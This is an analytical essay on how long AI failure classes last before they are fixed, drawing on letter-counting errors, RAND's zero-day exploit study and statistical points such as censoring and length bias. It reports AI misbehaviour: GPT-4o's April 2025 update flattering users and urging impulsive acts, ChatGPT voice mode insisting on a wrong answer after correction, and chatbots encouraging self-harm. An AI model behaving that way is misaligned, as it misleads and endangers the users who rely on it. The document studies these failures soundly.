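# Measuring the lifetimes of AI failure classes

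## What a failure lifetime is, and what a catalogue of lifetimes records

AI systems fail in recognisable ways, such as inventing a court case, agreeing with a false statement because the user made it, or miscounting the letters in a word. Some of these failures disappear with the developer's next model, while others recur in model after model for years. The lifetime of a failure is the time between its discovery and its repair. A catalogue of lifetimes records when each failure was discovered and when, if ever, it was repaired. Readers can use it to work out how long failures usually last and how many never seem to end. Researchers have compiled a roughly similar list for security flaws in software, but no published list appears to give both dates for AI failures.

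### The basic terms, with letter counting as the example

The letter r occurs three times in "strawberry". In 2024 most large language models, the systems that write the answers of chatbots such as ChatGPT, gave the count as two. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) attributes the error to how models receive text. Software first converts the text into tokens, which are numbers standing for words or pieces of words, so the model never receives the spelling of "strawberry". A *failure instance* is one observed occurrence of unwanted behaviour by one system, such as one wrong answer from one model.

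A *failure class* is a set of instances that count as the same failure under a written membership rule. The strawberry error could be a fault with a single word or a fault with counting letters in general, and the two would have different histories. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) reports that a representative group of models, tested on a large number of words, could recognise letters but not count them. How common a word was made no significant difference, and most models could not count correctly in words where a letter appears more than twice. These results favour the broader rule, under which any wrong count of a letter in a written word belongs to the class. The class also includes failures by more than one developer's models. LiFO's *Γιατί η AI της Google δεν μπορεί να γράψει σωστά τη λέξη*, a Greek news article relaying the technology site TechCrunch,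 reports that Google's AI search summaries found two p's in "Google". The company acknowledged that models still struggle with such counts.

The *onset* of a failure class is the date of the earliest system that shows it, whether or not anyone noticed. For letter counting, the onset is probably well before 2024, since older models also worked on tokens. The *discovery date* is the date on which a stated kind of evidence for the class first existed. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) credits the strawberry question to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in 2024. That question would set the discovery date in a catalogue where one striking example is enough, but if a systematic test is required, the date might be October 2024, when the paper itself appeared with results for 500 randomly chosen words.

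The *fix date* is the date the class first met the catalogue's written criterion for being fixed. The *lifetime* runs from the discovery date to the fix date unless the catalogue states another start. A catalogue can count lifetimes in months or in *model generations*, which are a developer's successive major releases, excluding minor updates.

The lifetime recorded for the letter-counting failure depends heavily on the criterion for deciding when it ended. By December 2024, according to the *Primer*, OpenAI's o1-preview gave the right answer for "strawberry" by taking the word apart and checking its work, which took about 22 seconds. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that in November 2025 the most advanced models answered the plain question correctly, but small changes to it still caused errors in ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini. Gemini failed when the word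 was misspelled with an extra r and a distracting parenthesis was added. The same paper presents screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers had trained recent models on this specific question.

On 28 April 2026, ChatGPT's official account on X announced that the chatbot could "at long last" count the r's in "strawberry". Users tried "cranberry", which also has three, and one of them got the answer "one". TechRadar's *ChatGPT anunció que por fin puede superar la sencilla prueba* (2026) reports that its writer got "two" when asking GPT-5.5 the cranberry question, and suspected a repair coded for specific cases. The strawberry question therefore has a fix date in 2024, 2025 or 2026, depending on which company's model is used and how many models must pass. The letter-counting class was still open in April 2026, at least a year and a half after its discovery.

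A catalogue has to record which system gave each answer, because a product may not be running the newest model. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a viral video in which ChatGPT's voice mode insisted, despite being corrected, that "seventeen" has three e's rather than four. According to Landymore, an OpenAI employee replied that voice mode was running an older model, GPT-Live-1, and had not passed the question to a stronger one, as it sometimes does. The video is therefore evidence about a product in use in September 2026, but not about GPT-6, the newest model at the time.

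### Why the length of a lifetime matters

Developers release models whose faults they know only in part, watch what happens in use, and repair what they find, a practice they often call iterative deployment. Whether it makes AI safe depends on how long repairs take compared with the pace of new models. Suppose that every new generation brings ten new failure classes. If a class stays open for half a generation on average, about five known classes are open at any one time. If it stays open for three generations, about thirty are open, even though new classes arrive at the same rate. This follows from Little's law in queueing theory, by which the average number waiting equals the arrival rate times the average wait.

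On the optimistic reading, most lifetimes are short. Millions of users find faults faster than any test team could, the developer repairs them, and each generation starts without most of the known faults of the one before. General progress can also close classes that nobody set out to repair. For example, o1-preview checks its own work, which helps with much more than counting letters. A class that stays open may do little harm once people know about it. In 2024, ChatGPT models that miscounted the r's in "strawberry" when asked directly got the right answer when a user asked them to list the letters first and then count the r's in the list. If this is the usual pattern, releasing imperfect models early is a reasonable way to learn about faults before they do much harm.

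On the pessimistic reading, many lifetimes are longer than the gap between model generations, so known faults accumulate. Repairs may also be narrow. A developer who trains a model on the one question that went viral fixes that question but not the wider class of failure, which is then harder to see. The lifetime also excludes the time before discovery, so a fault that appears rarely, or only in conditions that nobody monitors, can do damage for years that the lifetime doesn't include. Meanwhile, people give newer models more important work, so a fault that occurs no more often than before can do more harm each time. If this is the usual pattern, releasing models and repairing them afterwards exposes the public to a growing number of known faults.

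Letter counting gives some support to both. The leading models stopped making the original error within about two years, but other errors of the same class continued after that. One class cannot settle the question, and this one is harmless. The answer may well differ between kinds of failure, which is why it helps to collect lifetimes across many classes instead of relying on the best-known example.

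### A finished catalogue: RAND's study of zero-day exploits

The nearest thing to a finished catalogue comes from computer security. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the American policy research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied 207 zero-day exploits. A zero-day vulnerability is a software security flaw with no publicly released fix, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of such a flaw. The records span 2002 to 2016 and came from a private group of vulnerability researchers, which Ablon and Bogart call BUSBY to conceal its identity. The study was meant to help the United States government decide whether to keep the flaws it knew about for its own operations or report them for repair. The government had almost no data on how long such flaws stay secret.

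Three analysts spent a week going through BUSBY's code and documentation. They looked for three dates for each exploit:

- The *birth date* is the day on which a researcher discovered the vulnerability and judged it worth an exploit. The analysts took it from repository logs where they could, otherwise from the developers' notes, and in a few cases from a developer's memory.
- The *mature date* is the day of the first reliable, fully working exploit. The median time needed to develop one was 22 days.
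- The *death date* is the day on which an outside party discovered the vulnerability and disclosed it to the public. To find it, each analyst searched vulnerability databases, mailing lists and the open web for 30 to 45 minutes per vulnerability.

Ablon and Bogart had expected to sort the exploits into living and dead. They found the division too simple and ended with seven statuses.

| Status | Exploits | Meaning | Used for the lifetime estimates? |
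|---|---|---|---|
| Living | 66 | Publicly unknown, in a product that the vendor still maintains | Yes |
| Immortal | 13 | Publicly unknown, in a product that the vendor no longer maintains, so no patch will come | No |
| Security patch | 69 | An outside party found the flaw; an advisory or patch followed | Yes |
| Killed by the finder | 8 | BUSBY itself disclosed the flaw | No |
| Publicly shared | 6 | Someone discussed the flaw in public without an advisory or patch | Yes |
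| Code refactor | 21 | A revision of the code removed the flaw from current versions, apparently without anyone noticing it | No |
| Uncertain | 24 | Status unresolved after extensive searches | No |

Several of these would need a counterpart in an AI catalogue. A developer can retire a model without repairing its faults, which makes those faults immortal in RAND's sense. A new model generation can lack a failure that nobody tried to remove, much as rewriting the code removed 21 of BUSBY's flaws. Some exploits relied on flaws that were publicly known in one product but still secret in another, because a second company had reused the code. Ablon and Bogart gave each product its own record. An AI catalogue would also have to decide whether to keep separate records when one developer has repaired a failure and its competitor has not.

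Only 127 of the 207 records, or 61%, met the requirements of the lifetime analysis. Most of the other 80 dropped out because of their status rather than missing dates. The four statuses marked "No" in the table account for 66 of them, which leaves only about 14 that lacked a usable birth date. Even so, the loss is large for a catalogue whose compilers could read the finders' own files.

The 127 exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 8.8) and a median of 5.07 years. A quarter died within 1.51 years, and a quarter were expected to last beyond 9.53. The lower quartile is well supported because 26 exploits died in the first year alone. The upper quartile is less certain because it depends on a single death among the three exploits still under observation after nine years. About half of the exploits were still alive, so Ablon and Bogart had to extrapolate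 to estimate the average, and they assumed that the risk of death is the same at every age.

Ablon and Bogart also looked for characteristics that might predict a long or short life. They compared types of vulnerability, platforms such as Linux and Windows, open and closed source code, and classes of exploit, and found no statistically significant differences. Open and closed source code gave almost identical results. The result closest to significance came from pooling exploits that work remotely or through a user's own software and comparing them with all the rest. But with 63 deaths divided among as many as eight categories, only a very large difference would have been detectable. They accept that there may be no association, or simply too little data to show one. The same caution applies to any attempt to sort AI failures into patched, reduced and structural ones on a short record.

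Ablon and Bogart counted a flaw as dead when it was publicly discovered, not when it was repaired. They left out the time a vendor needs to produce a patch, and they found no patch for the six publicly shared flaws. The AI equivalent of their 6.9 years would run from when someone privately noticed a failure, perhaps inside the developer's own laboratory, to when the public learned of it. If a catalogue dates discovery by public evidence, the lifetime it records begins when that interval ends. The study's method is therefore worth following, but its 6.9-year figure does not indicate how long AI repairs take.

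Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, discussed what the study meant for the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, the procedure by which the United States government decides whether to disclose a flaw. He thought the figures would anchor debate about the process, and he repeated the study's warning that its dataset was small and possibly unusual. He added that critics of secrecy worry mainly about rival intelligence services finding the same flaws in secret. The study's end date, public discovery, is only a stand-in for that and may err in either direction.

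### Why open cases still count

When Ablon and Bogart closed their records on 1 March 2016, 64 of the 127 exploits were still alive. Their full lifetimes were unknown, but it would be a mistake to leave them out for that reason.

Suppose ten failure classes were all discovered three years ago. Developers fixed four of them after one year, and six are still open. The average lifetime of the fixed ones is one year, which is misleading because most of the ten have already lasted three times as long. Treating the six as if they ended today raises the average to 2.2 years, which is still too low because none of the six has ended. An observer knows only that each of them lasted at least three years. Statisticians call such a record *censored*, and medical researchers often have to deal with them because many patients are still alive when a trial closes.

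The remedy is to count each open case only for as long as somebody watched it. RAND's table of survival by year shows how this works. The first year begins with 127 exploits. During that year 26 die, and 5 more leave the count because they were less than a year old when the records closed. The other 96 enter the second year, and the procedure repeats. An exploit that BUSBY found in 2012 therefore adds to what is known about the first few years of life, but not about the tenth. The yearly counts are used to calculate the survival curve, which is the estimated share of exploits still alive at each age.

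The method assumes, as Ablon and Bogart state, that the cases that drop out of view have much the same prospects as those that stay. A closing date set by the calendar is usually harmless, but other reasons for losing sight of a case can bias the estimate in either direction. For example, if researchers stop testing a failure because they are confident that it has gone, or if a developer withdraws a model because a failure proved impossible to repair, the cases that disappear differ from those that remain. RAND's data may have a slight problem of this kind, because some 20 to 30 exploits never entered the dataset for reasons of operational sensitivity. An exploit in current use is presumably still alive, so leaving these out would make lifetimes look somewhat shorter than they were.

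A catalogue would record letter counting as a censored case with a lifetime of at least eighteen months, from October 2024 to the "cranberry" answers of April 2026.

### What exists for AI, and which dates are missing

AI researchers and the organisations that monitor AI keep several kinds of record that contain part of what a catalogue needs. Incident databases collect reports of harm or near-harm involving AI systems. A typical entry records one or more failure instances, with the date, the system and the people affected. The earliest entry for a given kind of failure shows that onset was no later than the date of that event, which can also serve as the discovery date if the catalogue accepts incident reports as evidence. These databases usually lack a fix date, because their compilers seldom check whether later models still have the fault. A lack of new reports is poor evidence of repair,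 since journalists and users lose interest in a failure long before it ends.

Failure surveys come closer to a list of classes. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) sorts failures by the kind of reasoning involved and by whether the fault is fundamental to the model's design, limited to one area of application, or a matter of unstable answers when the wording changes. For each failure it gives a definition, the existing studies, likely causes and possible remedies. The earliest study cited for a failure gives the latest date by which it could have been discovered. The survey doesn't record when failures were fixed, and its findings show how hard such a date would be to assign. It reports that GPT-3 largely failed the standard tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes. Newer models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini solve many of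 these tests, but their reasoning still breaks down under small changes to the task. Whether a catalogue listed this class as fixed would depend on how strict its criterion was.

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule, give results that can be compared across models, which databases and surveys do not. The 500 words in *LLM The Genius Paradox* could serve as a benchmark, with questions about how many letters a word has, how many of them are distinct, and whether a given string occurs in it. But a benchmark's publication date shows when the test was built, which may be long after people first noticed the failure. Scores can give a fix date only if someone decides beforehand what score counts as fixed and keeps running the test on new models. Many benchmarks also combine several failure classes into one score, so the total can stay the same when one class is fixed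 and another appears.

The history of letter counting has to be pieced together from papers, news reports and a company's post on X. The tests they report used different questions and different models, so no two points in the sequence measure quite the same thing. RAND's analysts could skip much of this work when they used BUSBY's logs, because the finders had recorded the dates at the time.

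## Deciding what counts as one failure class

If a model starts answering the strawberry question correctly but still gets the cranberry question wrong, a catalogue can record the strawberry failure as fixed only if it lists the two separately instead of grouping them under letter counting. Its compilers face the same choice for every failure, and that choice can affect a recorded lifetime as much as anything the developer did.

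### Five levels of grouping

Failures can be grouped at several levels, from the exact words of one prompt to the way a developer trained the model. The table's example is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter users or to agree with them when it should not.

| Level | Instances belong together if they share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | The exact input | One request for an opinion on one bad business plan |
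| Surface symptom | What the user sees | Undeserved praise or agreement |
| Triggering condition | The circumstances that bring the failure out | The user states an opinion before asking the question |
| Internal mechanism | The process inside the model | An internal representation of the user's view that overrides the model's own answer (a hypothetical case) |
| Training cause | The part of training that produced the behaviour | Rewards for answers that users liked |

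A single prompt is the easiest to check, since anyone can type it in and see the result. It is also the easiest to fix without fixing anything else, which users suspected had happened when they tried "cranberry". Single prompts are better used as test items within a wider class.

Defining a class by its surface symptom suits outsiders, who can see a model's answers but not its workings. But one symptom can have many unrelated causes. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorted 705 failures that users of the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models had reported, by symptom and by root cause. Of these, 431 were crashes, with causes including memory shortages, clashing software versions and wrong settings. A class called "crashes" would stay open while any of these causes remained, and the record would not show that developers had removed the others. The choice of level also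 changed how the three model families compared, because their mix of symptoms differed while their root causes were much the same.

A triggering condition is a natural basis for a probe set because it shows a tester what to vary. Someone testing letter counting, for example, can easily find more words in which a letter appears more than twice. But it is hard to know when to stop dividing failures into narrower classes. Sycophancy might depend on whether the user states an opinion, objects to an answer, claims to be an expert or has talked to the chatbot for weeks, and every combination could become its own class.

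Grouping failures by internal mechanism seems most promising for predicting how long they will last, because a failure might last as long as the mechanism behind it. But researchers often don't know the mechanism, and behaviour can change while the mechanism stays the same. OpenAI's o1-preview still received tokens instead of letters, but it counted the r's in "strawberry" correctly by breaking the word into letters. A failure class defined by tokenization would have remained open even if the wrong answers had stopped.

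The training cause matters most to developers because one change in training may remove many symptoms. Some failures are fairly easy to trace to training. For example, the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" cannot work out that B is A, depends on the order in which the training text states a fact. In other cases, outsiders can only guess at the cause, and the developer may not be sure either.

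Classes can also overlap when a list mixes symptoms, triggers and causes. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists fifteen failure modes, including hallucination (a symptom), ambiguous prompts (a trigger) and cost-cutting by the operator (a cause). If an ambiguous prompt leads a model to invent a fact, the event belongs to two of these classes. This does little harm in Vinay's paper, which is a guide to diagnosis, but a catalogue of lifetimes would count the event twice, and a repair might close one record and leave the other open.

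### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to the company's post of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It announced the rollback in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which a thread on the company's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o / OpenAI News 2025* (2025), dates to 29 April.

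If the class is the behaviour of that one update, OpenAI discovered it on 27 April and ended it on about 29 April, a lifetime of two days. For sycophancy in general, neither of OpenAI's posts gives a reason to enter a fix date, and only retests of later models could supply one. OpenAI withdrew the faulty version without repairing it, and said in its first post that it was still testing fixes. That post described the restored version as "more balanced", which only compares it with the faulty one. The second post also suggests that the tendency was older than the update, since it says the main reward signal, a score used in training to make some answers more likely than others, "had been holding sycophancy in check" until the update weakened it. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the checks before release included no specific test for it.

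A class defined by training cause would have needed revision within days, because OpenAI changed its explanation of the cause. In its first post, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback from users. Three days later, it gave an "early assessment" that several changes, including new uses of feedback, memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial but may together have caused the problem.

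Even the word "sycophancy" can refer to a symptom or to its cause. OpenAI's first post described the symptom, calling the update "overly flattering or agreeable". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, published that July, made a claim about the cause, describing a model that "single-mindedly" pursues human approval. A chatbot that praises everyone because its operator told it to be encouraging fits OpenAI's description but perhaps not Georgetown's.

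### How splitting changes the result

Suppose testers find eight variants of sycophancy over four years, one every six months, such as praise for bad poems and agreement with wrong sums. The developer fixes each variant three months after its discovery, but a broad test of sycophancy still finds the behaviour at the end of the four years. These events can be recorded accurately in two ways. A catalogue of variants has eight closed records with a median lifetime of three months, while a catalogue of classes has one record, censored at 48 months because the class has not been fixed.

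One such decision can change the result for a whole catalogue. If the catalogue also contains seven unrelated classes, each fixed after 24 months, counting sycophancy as a single class gives eight records with a median lifetime of 24 months. Splitting sycophancy into its eight variants, each lasting three months, gives fifteen records with a median of three months. The split also makes the sample look larger than it is, because the eight variants come from one underlying tendency and are not independent evidence about how long failures last.

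When a failure becomes famous, many people try variations on it, and the developer has a reason to repair each one quickly. A catalogue that opens a separate record for every variation will fill up with short lifetimes from the most famous failures.

Merging failures into broad classes can also mislead. A class called "false statements" will probably never close, however much models improve, and a catalogue of such classes would contain only open records. It would also hide the eight repairs in the example, each of which may have helped users.

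### How existing lists count

Computer security has separate lists for single flaws and for types of flaw. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) lists publicly known flaws in particular pieces of software. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types, such as SQL injection, in which a program passes a user's text to a database as if it were a command. A vendor can patch a single flaw, but no patch can eliminate SQL injection as a type because any programmer can introduce it again in new software. RAND's study of zero-day exploits followed individual flaws, so the lifetimes it reports do not apply to types of flaw.

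The main test for whether two flaws need separate CVE numbers is whether each can be fixed without the other. This works reasonably well for ordinary software, where a patch changes particular lines of code, but badly for language models. A developer can train a model on the strawberry question alone, so almost every prompt would count as a separate flaw.

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) names CVE as one of the inspirations for the database. The database's editors soon had to decide how to count repeats. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) give the example of facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints. If editors received a report for every Palestinian the system misidentified, they could not process each one as a new incident. The paper proposed filing repeats as *variants*, which are incidents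 with the same causative factors, similar harms and the same AI systems as a known incident. A variant takes the original incident's number followed by a number of its own. Harms that have yet to occur or be detected go into a separate category, "issues".

The numbering would suit a catalogue of lifetimes, but the requirement that the system be the same would not. If a new model repeated its predecessor's failure, an editor who applied that requirement strictly would open a new incident, so no record could last longer than the model in which it began. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) uses a looser definition that requires only similar "system-level characteristics". A successor model might well have these, in which case both models' failures could be included in a single, longer record.

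Rules of this kind also affect the totals. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Part of the gap probably comes from collection, since volunteers submit reports to the AI Incident Database while the OECD's software filters a news feed. But the software also groups articles within a four-day window, so a story that returns to the news a week later can become a second incident. Editors of the AI Incident Database sometimes put a cluster of events under one title. Mengesha and colleagues found 12 entries in that database for 2025 about chatbots that had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, and estimated that they covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

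The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) resembles CWE in listing types of failure. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) developed it from records of language models working together, drawn from seven software frameworks and more than 200 tasks. Its 14 failure modes, grouped into three categories, include repeating a step and losing the conversation history. The annotators added, removed and merged modes as they worked. That is normal when building a taxonomy, but in a catalogue that is already recording lifetimes, each such change would alter the results.

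New kinds of system can also make old failure classes obsolete. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies teams whose members act for different people and keep private information. It matches each of its failure modes to the nearest one in MAST and finds that some are shared, some are more acute in these teams, some change meaning and some have no equivalent. Three MAST modes, including the loss of conversation history, depend on a shared process and do not arise when each agent holds its own context. A careless cataloguer could record these modes as fixed when a change in the type of system has ruled them out.

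### Do two people sort failures the same way?

A membership rule is of little use if two people apply it differently. The simplest check is to have both of them code the same cases and count how often they agree, but some agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the share of cases on which two coders would agree if each kept the same overall proportion of yes and no answers but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the table, two coders decide whether each of 60 transcripts belongs to a failure class. The counts are invented.

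| | Common class | Rare class |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders say yes | 41 | 2 |
| Only the first coder says yes | 3 | 3 |
| Only the second coder says yes | 3 | 3 |
| Both coders say no | 13 | 52 |
| Observed agreement | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Chance agreement | 0.609 | 0.847 |
| Kappa | 0.74 | 0.35 |

For the common class, each coder says yes to 44 of the 60 transcripts. The probability that both say yes by chance is therefore (44/60)², or about 0.54, and the probability that both say no by chance is (16/60)², or about 0.07, for a total of 0.61. The coders disagree about six transcripts in each column, but kappa is much lower for the rare class, where they agree on only two of the eight transcripts that at least one of them accepts.

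The common-class column matches the result in *Where Did the Repair First Go Wrong?* (2026), in which two people checked 60 suspected failures by AI agents that repair security flaws. They agreed on 54 (90%), which gave a kappa of 0.74. A catalogue that reported only percentage agreement would make its classes look more reliable than they are.

Cemri and colleagues report a kappa of 0.88 for MAST, reached after three rounds of labelling. Three annotators labelled five records in each round, and the definitions were revised between rounds. Kappa was 0.79 on systems outside the original set, which is probably a better guide to how the definitions would work for a new catalogue. Kappa between a language model and the human labels ranged from 0.58 to 0.77 depending on the setup, so automatic sorting would need to be checked separately.

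High average agreement between coders can hide one badly defined class. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people labelled 536 failures of multi-agent systems. Their kappa, in a version for more than two coders, was only 0.374 on the class for repeated or stalled progress, and the researchers added an explicit rule for deciding such cases. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.85 after five rounds, but agreement was weaker where coders had to judge the quality of an agent's thinking. Coders agreed more easily on failures that left concrete evidence, such as a code file that contradicts the written report. Sycophancy is likely to be one of the harder classes to label, because coders must decide how much praise an idea deserves.

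Causes can be even harder to agree on. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three annotators marked the steps that had led to each failure. All three agreed on 16.2% of the marked steps, while 56.1% had a mark from only one annotator. Yet Yu and colleagues obtained kappas above 0.92 for both root causes and symptoms. Their coders had error logs and discussions with the software's maintainers, which may explain the higher agreement. Users who report that a chatbot flattered them can't provide this kind of evidence.

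Even a very high kappa does not show that a class is worth tracking. For example, two people would agree almost perfectly about which wrong answers contain the letter q, but that class would not be worth tracking.

### A procedure for a catalogue

These problems suggest five working rules.

1. **Write the membership rule before the outcome is known.** The rule should state its level and give examples of what is in and what is out. For sycophancy it might read: "The model endorses a claim or plan that it rejects when the same request comes without the user's opinion." Someone who writes the rule after seeing which prompts a new model passes can easily draw the boundary around the successes, even without meaning to.
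2. **Keep parent and child records.** The parent is the broad behaviour and the children are its variants, each with its own dates. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 would be a closed child of an open parent.
3. **Log every merge and split.** The log should give the date, the reason and the lifetimes before and after the change. The old records should stay available. If a change in design means that a failure can no longer arise, the record should state this instead of showing a fix.
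4. **Have two people code a sample independently.** They should not know the model's name or release date, since either could suggest the answer. Studies mentioned above used samples of 50 and 60, but a rare class needs a sample with enough likely members to test the rule. The catalogue should publish a kappa for each class, calculated before the coders discuss their disagreements. If it is low, the compilers should rewrite the rule and try it on fresh cases.
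5. **Report lifetimes at two levels.** Each summary should appear once for parents and once for children, along with the number of children per parent, so that readers can see whether one famous failure dominates the figures.

### Which conclusions survive regrouping?

A sceptic may object that any grouping is arbitrary because failures have no natural boundaries. A developer could then split classes to report shorter lifetimes, and a critic could merge them to report longer ones. The procedure above makes this easier to notice, but it doesn't show that any one grouping is right.

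The objection is correct about many summary figures, including the median lifetime, the share of classes fixed within a year and the number of classes open at once, which all depend on how failures are grouped. In the sycophancy example, a new variant appears every six months and lasts three months, so an average of 0.5 variants are open at any time, whereas sycophancy counted as a single class is open throughout.

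Some conclusions depend less on how classes are drawn, because merging variants into a broader class can only lengthen the recorded lifetime. A parent class lasts at least as long as its longest-lived child, provided that its discovery date is no later than its earliest child's and it counts as fixed only when all its children are. So if even narrow variants last for years, the broader classes containing them do too, and if a broad class is fixed within months, its variants were fixed at least as quickly. When the children are short-lived but the parent is long-lived, as in the sycophancy example, the catalogue has to give both lifetimes to show that the developer repairs each variant quickly without removing the general tendency.

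Comparisons can also be checked by regrouping the failures. If invented citations outlast arithmetic errors whether each is treated as one broad class or split into variants, the grouping is unlikely to have caused the difference. The comparison of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen would fail this check because the three differed when failures were grouped by symptom but hardly at all when they were grouped by root cause.

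Each observation is a record of the answer a particular model gave to a particular prompt on a particular date, and it stays the same however the failures are grouped. If the catalogue publishes these observations along with its labels, a reader who rejects its classes can define others and recalculate the lifetimes.

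## Choosing which failures enter, and the bias towards long-lived ones

Compilers will include too many long-lived failures if they choose them by the quickest method, which is to list well-known ones, such as invented citations, flattery and letter counting, and add whatever recent papers describe as open problems. Few people remember a failure that a developer repairs within weeks, and it has much less time to attract papers, news stories or complaints than one that stays open for three years. The average lifetime calculated from the list would therefore be too long even if every date in it were correct.

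### How far a list of open failures exaggerates

Statisticians call this distortion *length bias*, and it also occurs outside computing. *Uniform convergence of the empirical cumulative distribution function under informative selection* (2012) gives the example of shopping mall surveys, where interviewers are more likely to meet people who stay longer.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose testers discover ten failure classes every year. Developers fix eight after half a year and the other two after eight years. The true mean lifetime is (8 × 0.5 + 2 × 8) / 10 = 2.0 years, and the median is 0.5 years.

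Now suppose somebody lists every class that is open today. The list contains the 4 short-lived classes discovered in the past six months and the 16 long-lived classes discovered in the past eight years. Their mean lifetime is (4 × 0.5 + 16 × 8) / 20 = 6.5 years, more than three times the true mean, because long-lived classes make up a fifth of all discoveries but four-fifths of the list.

The same reasoning works for any mix of lifetimes. *On Species Persistence-Time Distributions* (2012), an ecology paper, describes the problem of finding which sticks of different lengths, placed along a line, cross a given point. Here each stick is a failure class, running from its discovery date to its fix date, and the point is the day somebody makes the list.

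1. Let f(t) be the share of newly discovered classes that have a lifetime of t years, and let μ be the mean lifetime of all discovered classes. If testers discover r classes a year, then r·f(t) of them have lifetime t.
2. A class with lifetime t is open today only if testers discovered it within the past t years. The number of such classes open today is therefore r·f(t)·t.
3. Adding these numbers up for every possible lifetime gives the total number open, which is r·μ, because the sum of t·f(t) is the mean. This is Little's law again.
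4. Dividing step 2 by step 3 gives the share of open classes that have lifetime t. It is t·f(t)/μ, and the discovery rate r has cancelled out.
5. To get the mean lifetime of the open classes, multiply each lifetime by its share and add up the results. This gives the sum of t²·f(t) divided by μ, or the mean of the squared lifetimes divided by the mean lifetime.
6. The variance σ², a measure of how much lifetimes differ, equals the mean of the squares minus μ². The mean of the squares is therefore μ² + σ², and dividing it by μ gives μ + σ²/μ.

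In the example, the mean of the squared lifetimes is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 64 = 13. The variance is therefore 13 − 4 = 9, and the formula gives 2 + 9/2 = 6.5 years, as before. When lifetimes vary continuously, f(t) is a probability density and integrals replace the sums. *Size bias for one and all* (Arratia, Goldstein and Kochman, 2013) gives the density in this form and a general rule from which the mean follows.

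The exaggeration is σ²/μ, so it would disappear if all failures lasted equally long, and it grows as lifetimes become more unequal. Arratia and colleagues begin with the wait for a bus. Suppose buses come at random moments, ten minutes apart on average. A passenger is more likely to arrive during a long gap than a short one, so the gap in which passengers arrive averages twenty minutes, and their average wait is ten minutes rather than five.

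Someone who lists open failure classes can see only how old they are so far, not their full lifetimes. On average an open class is halfway through its life, so the 20 open classes in the example have a mean age of 3.25 years. Even this is well above the true mean lifetime of 2.0 years.

Other ways of collecting failures from the same example give other results.

| What the compiler collects | Short-lived classes | Long-lived classes | Mean lifetime (years) |
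|---|---|---|---|
| Every class discovered in one year | 8 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Every class open on one day | 4 | 16 | 6.5 |
| Every class open at any time in a two-year period | 20 | 20 | 4.25 |
| Every class both discovered and fixed in the past three years | 20 | 0 | 0.5 |

The last row has the opposite bias. A list of recent successful repairs cannot include a failure that takes eight years to fix, so its mean lifetime is far too short. This is a real danger for AI because ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, so failures first noticed in it and already fixed cannot have lasted long.

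The formula also assumes that testers discover failures at a steady rate and that lifetimes do not change over time. *Pseudo‐Observation Approach for Length‐Biased Cox Proportional Hazards Model* calls the steady-rate condition the stationarity assumption. This assumption probably does not hold for AI, where many more people test models now than a few years ago. If discoveries in the example doubled every year, recent classes would make up much of the list, and the mean lifetime of the open classes would fall from 6.5 years to about 3.9. That is still almost twice the true mean, but applying the standard formula in reverse would not correct it accurately.

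### Mathematical conjectures on Wikipedia

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, measured the lifetimes of mathematical conjectures (statements proposed as true without a proof), using a list that depends on fame. In 2014 the group collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when mathematicians proposed each one and, where applicable, resolved it. It updated the list in 2020. Bergal (2020), in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, estimated the survival curve with the Kaplan-Meier method, a standard way of including censored cases.

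The curve closely matched an exponential with a half-life of 117 years, where half of the conjectures still open at any age are resolved in the next 117 years. Bergal rounds this to about 100 years, "conditioned on being remembered as a notable conjecture". The condition is necessary because the Kaplan-Meier method accounts for listed conjectures that are still open, but not for those that never reached the list. Mathematicians presumably settle many conjectures within months of posing them, and few of those would be mentioned on Wikipedia.

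Bergal names three possible biases. Conjectures that were especially hard to solve may be more notable, which would make the estimated half-life too long. Old conjectures may be more likely to be remembered if they have been solved, which would leave old unsolved ones off the list and make the estimate too short. Very recent solutions are probably also easier to remember, which matters because the rate at which mathematicians pose conjectures has probably changed. Bergal does not estimate the size of these effects, so the net error could be in either direction. The far end of the curve is also based on few conjectures.

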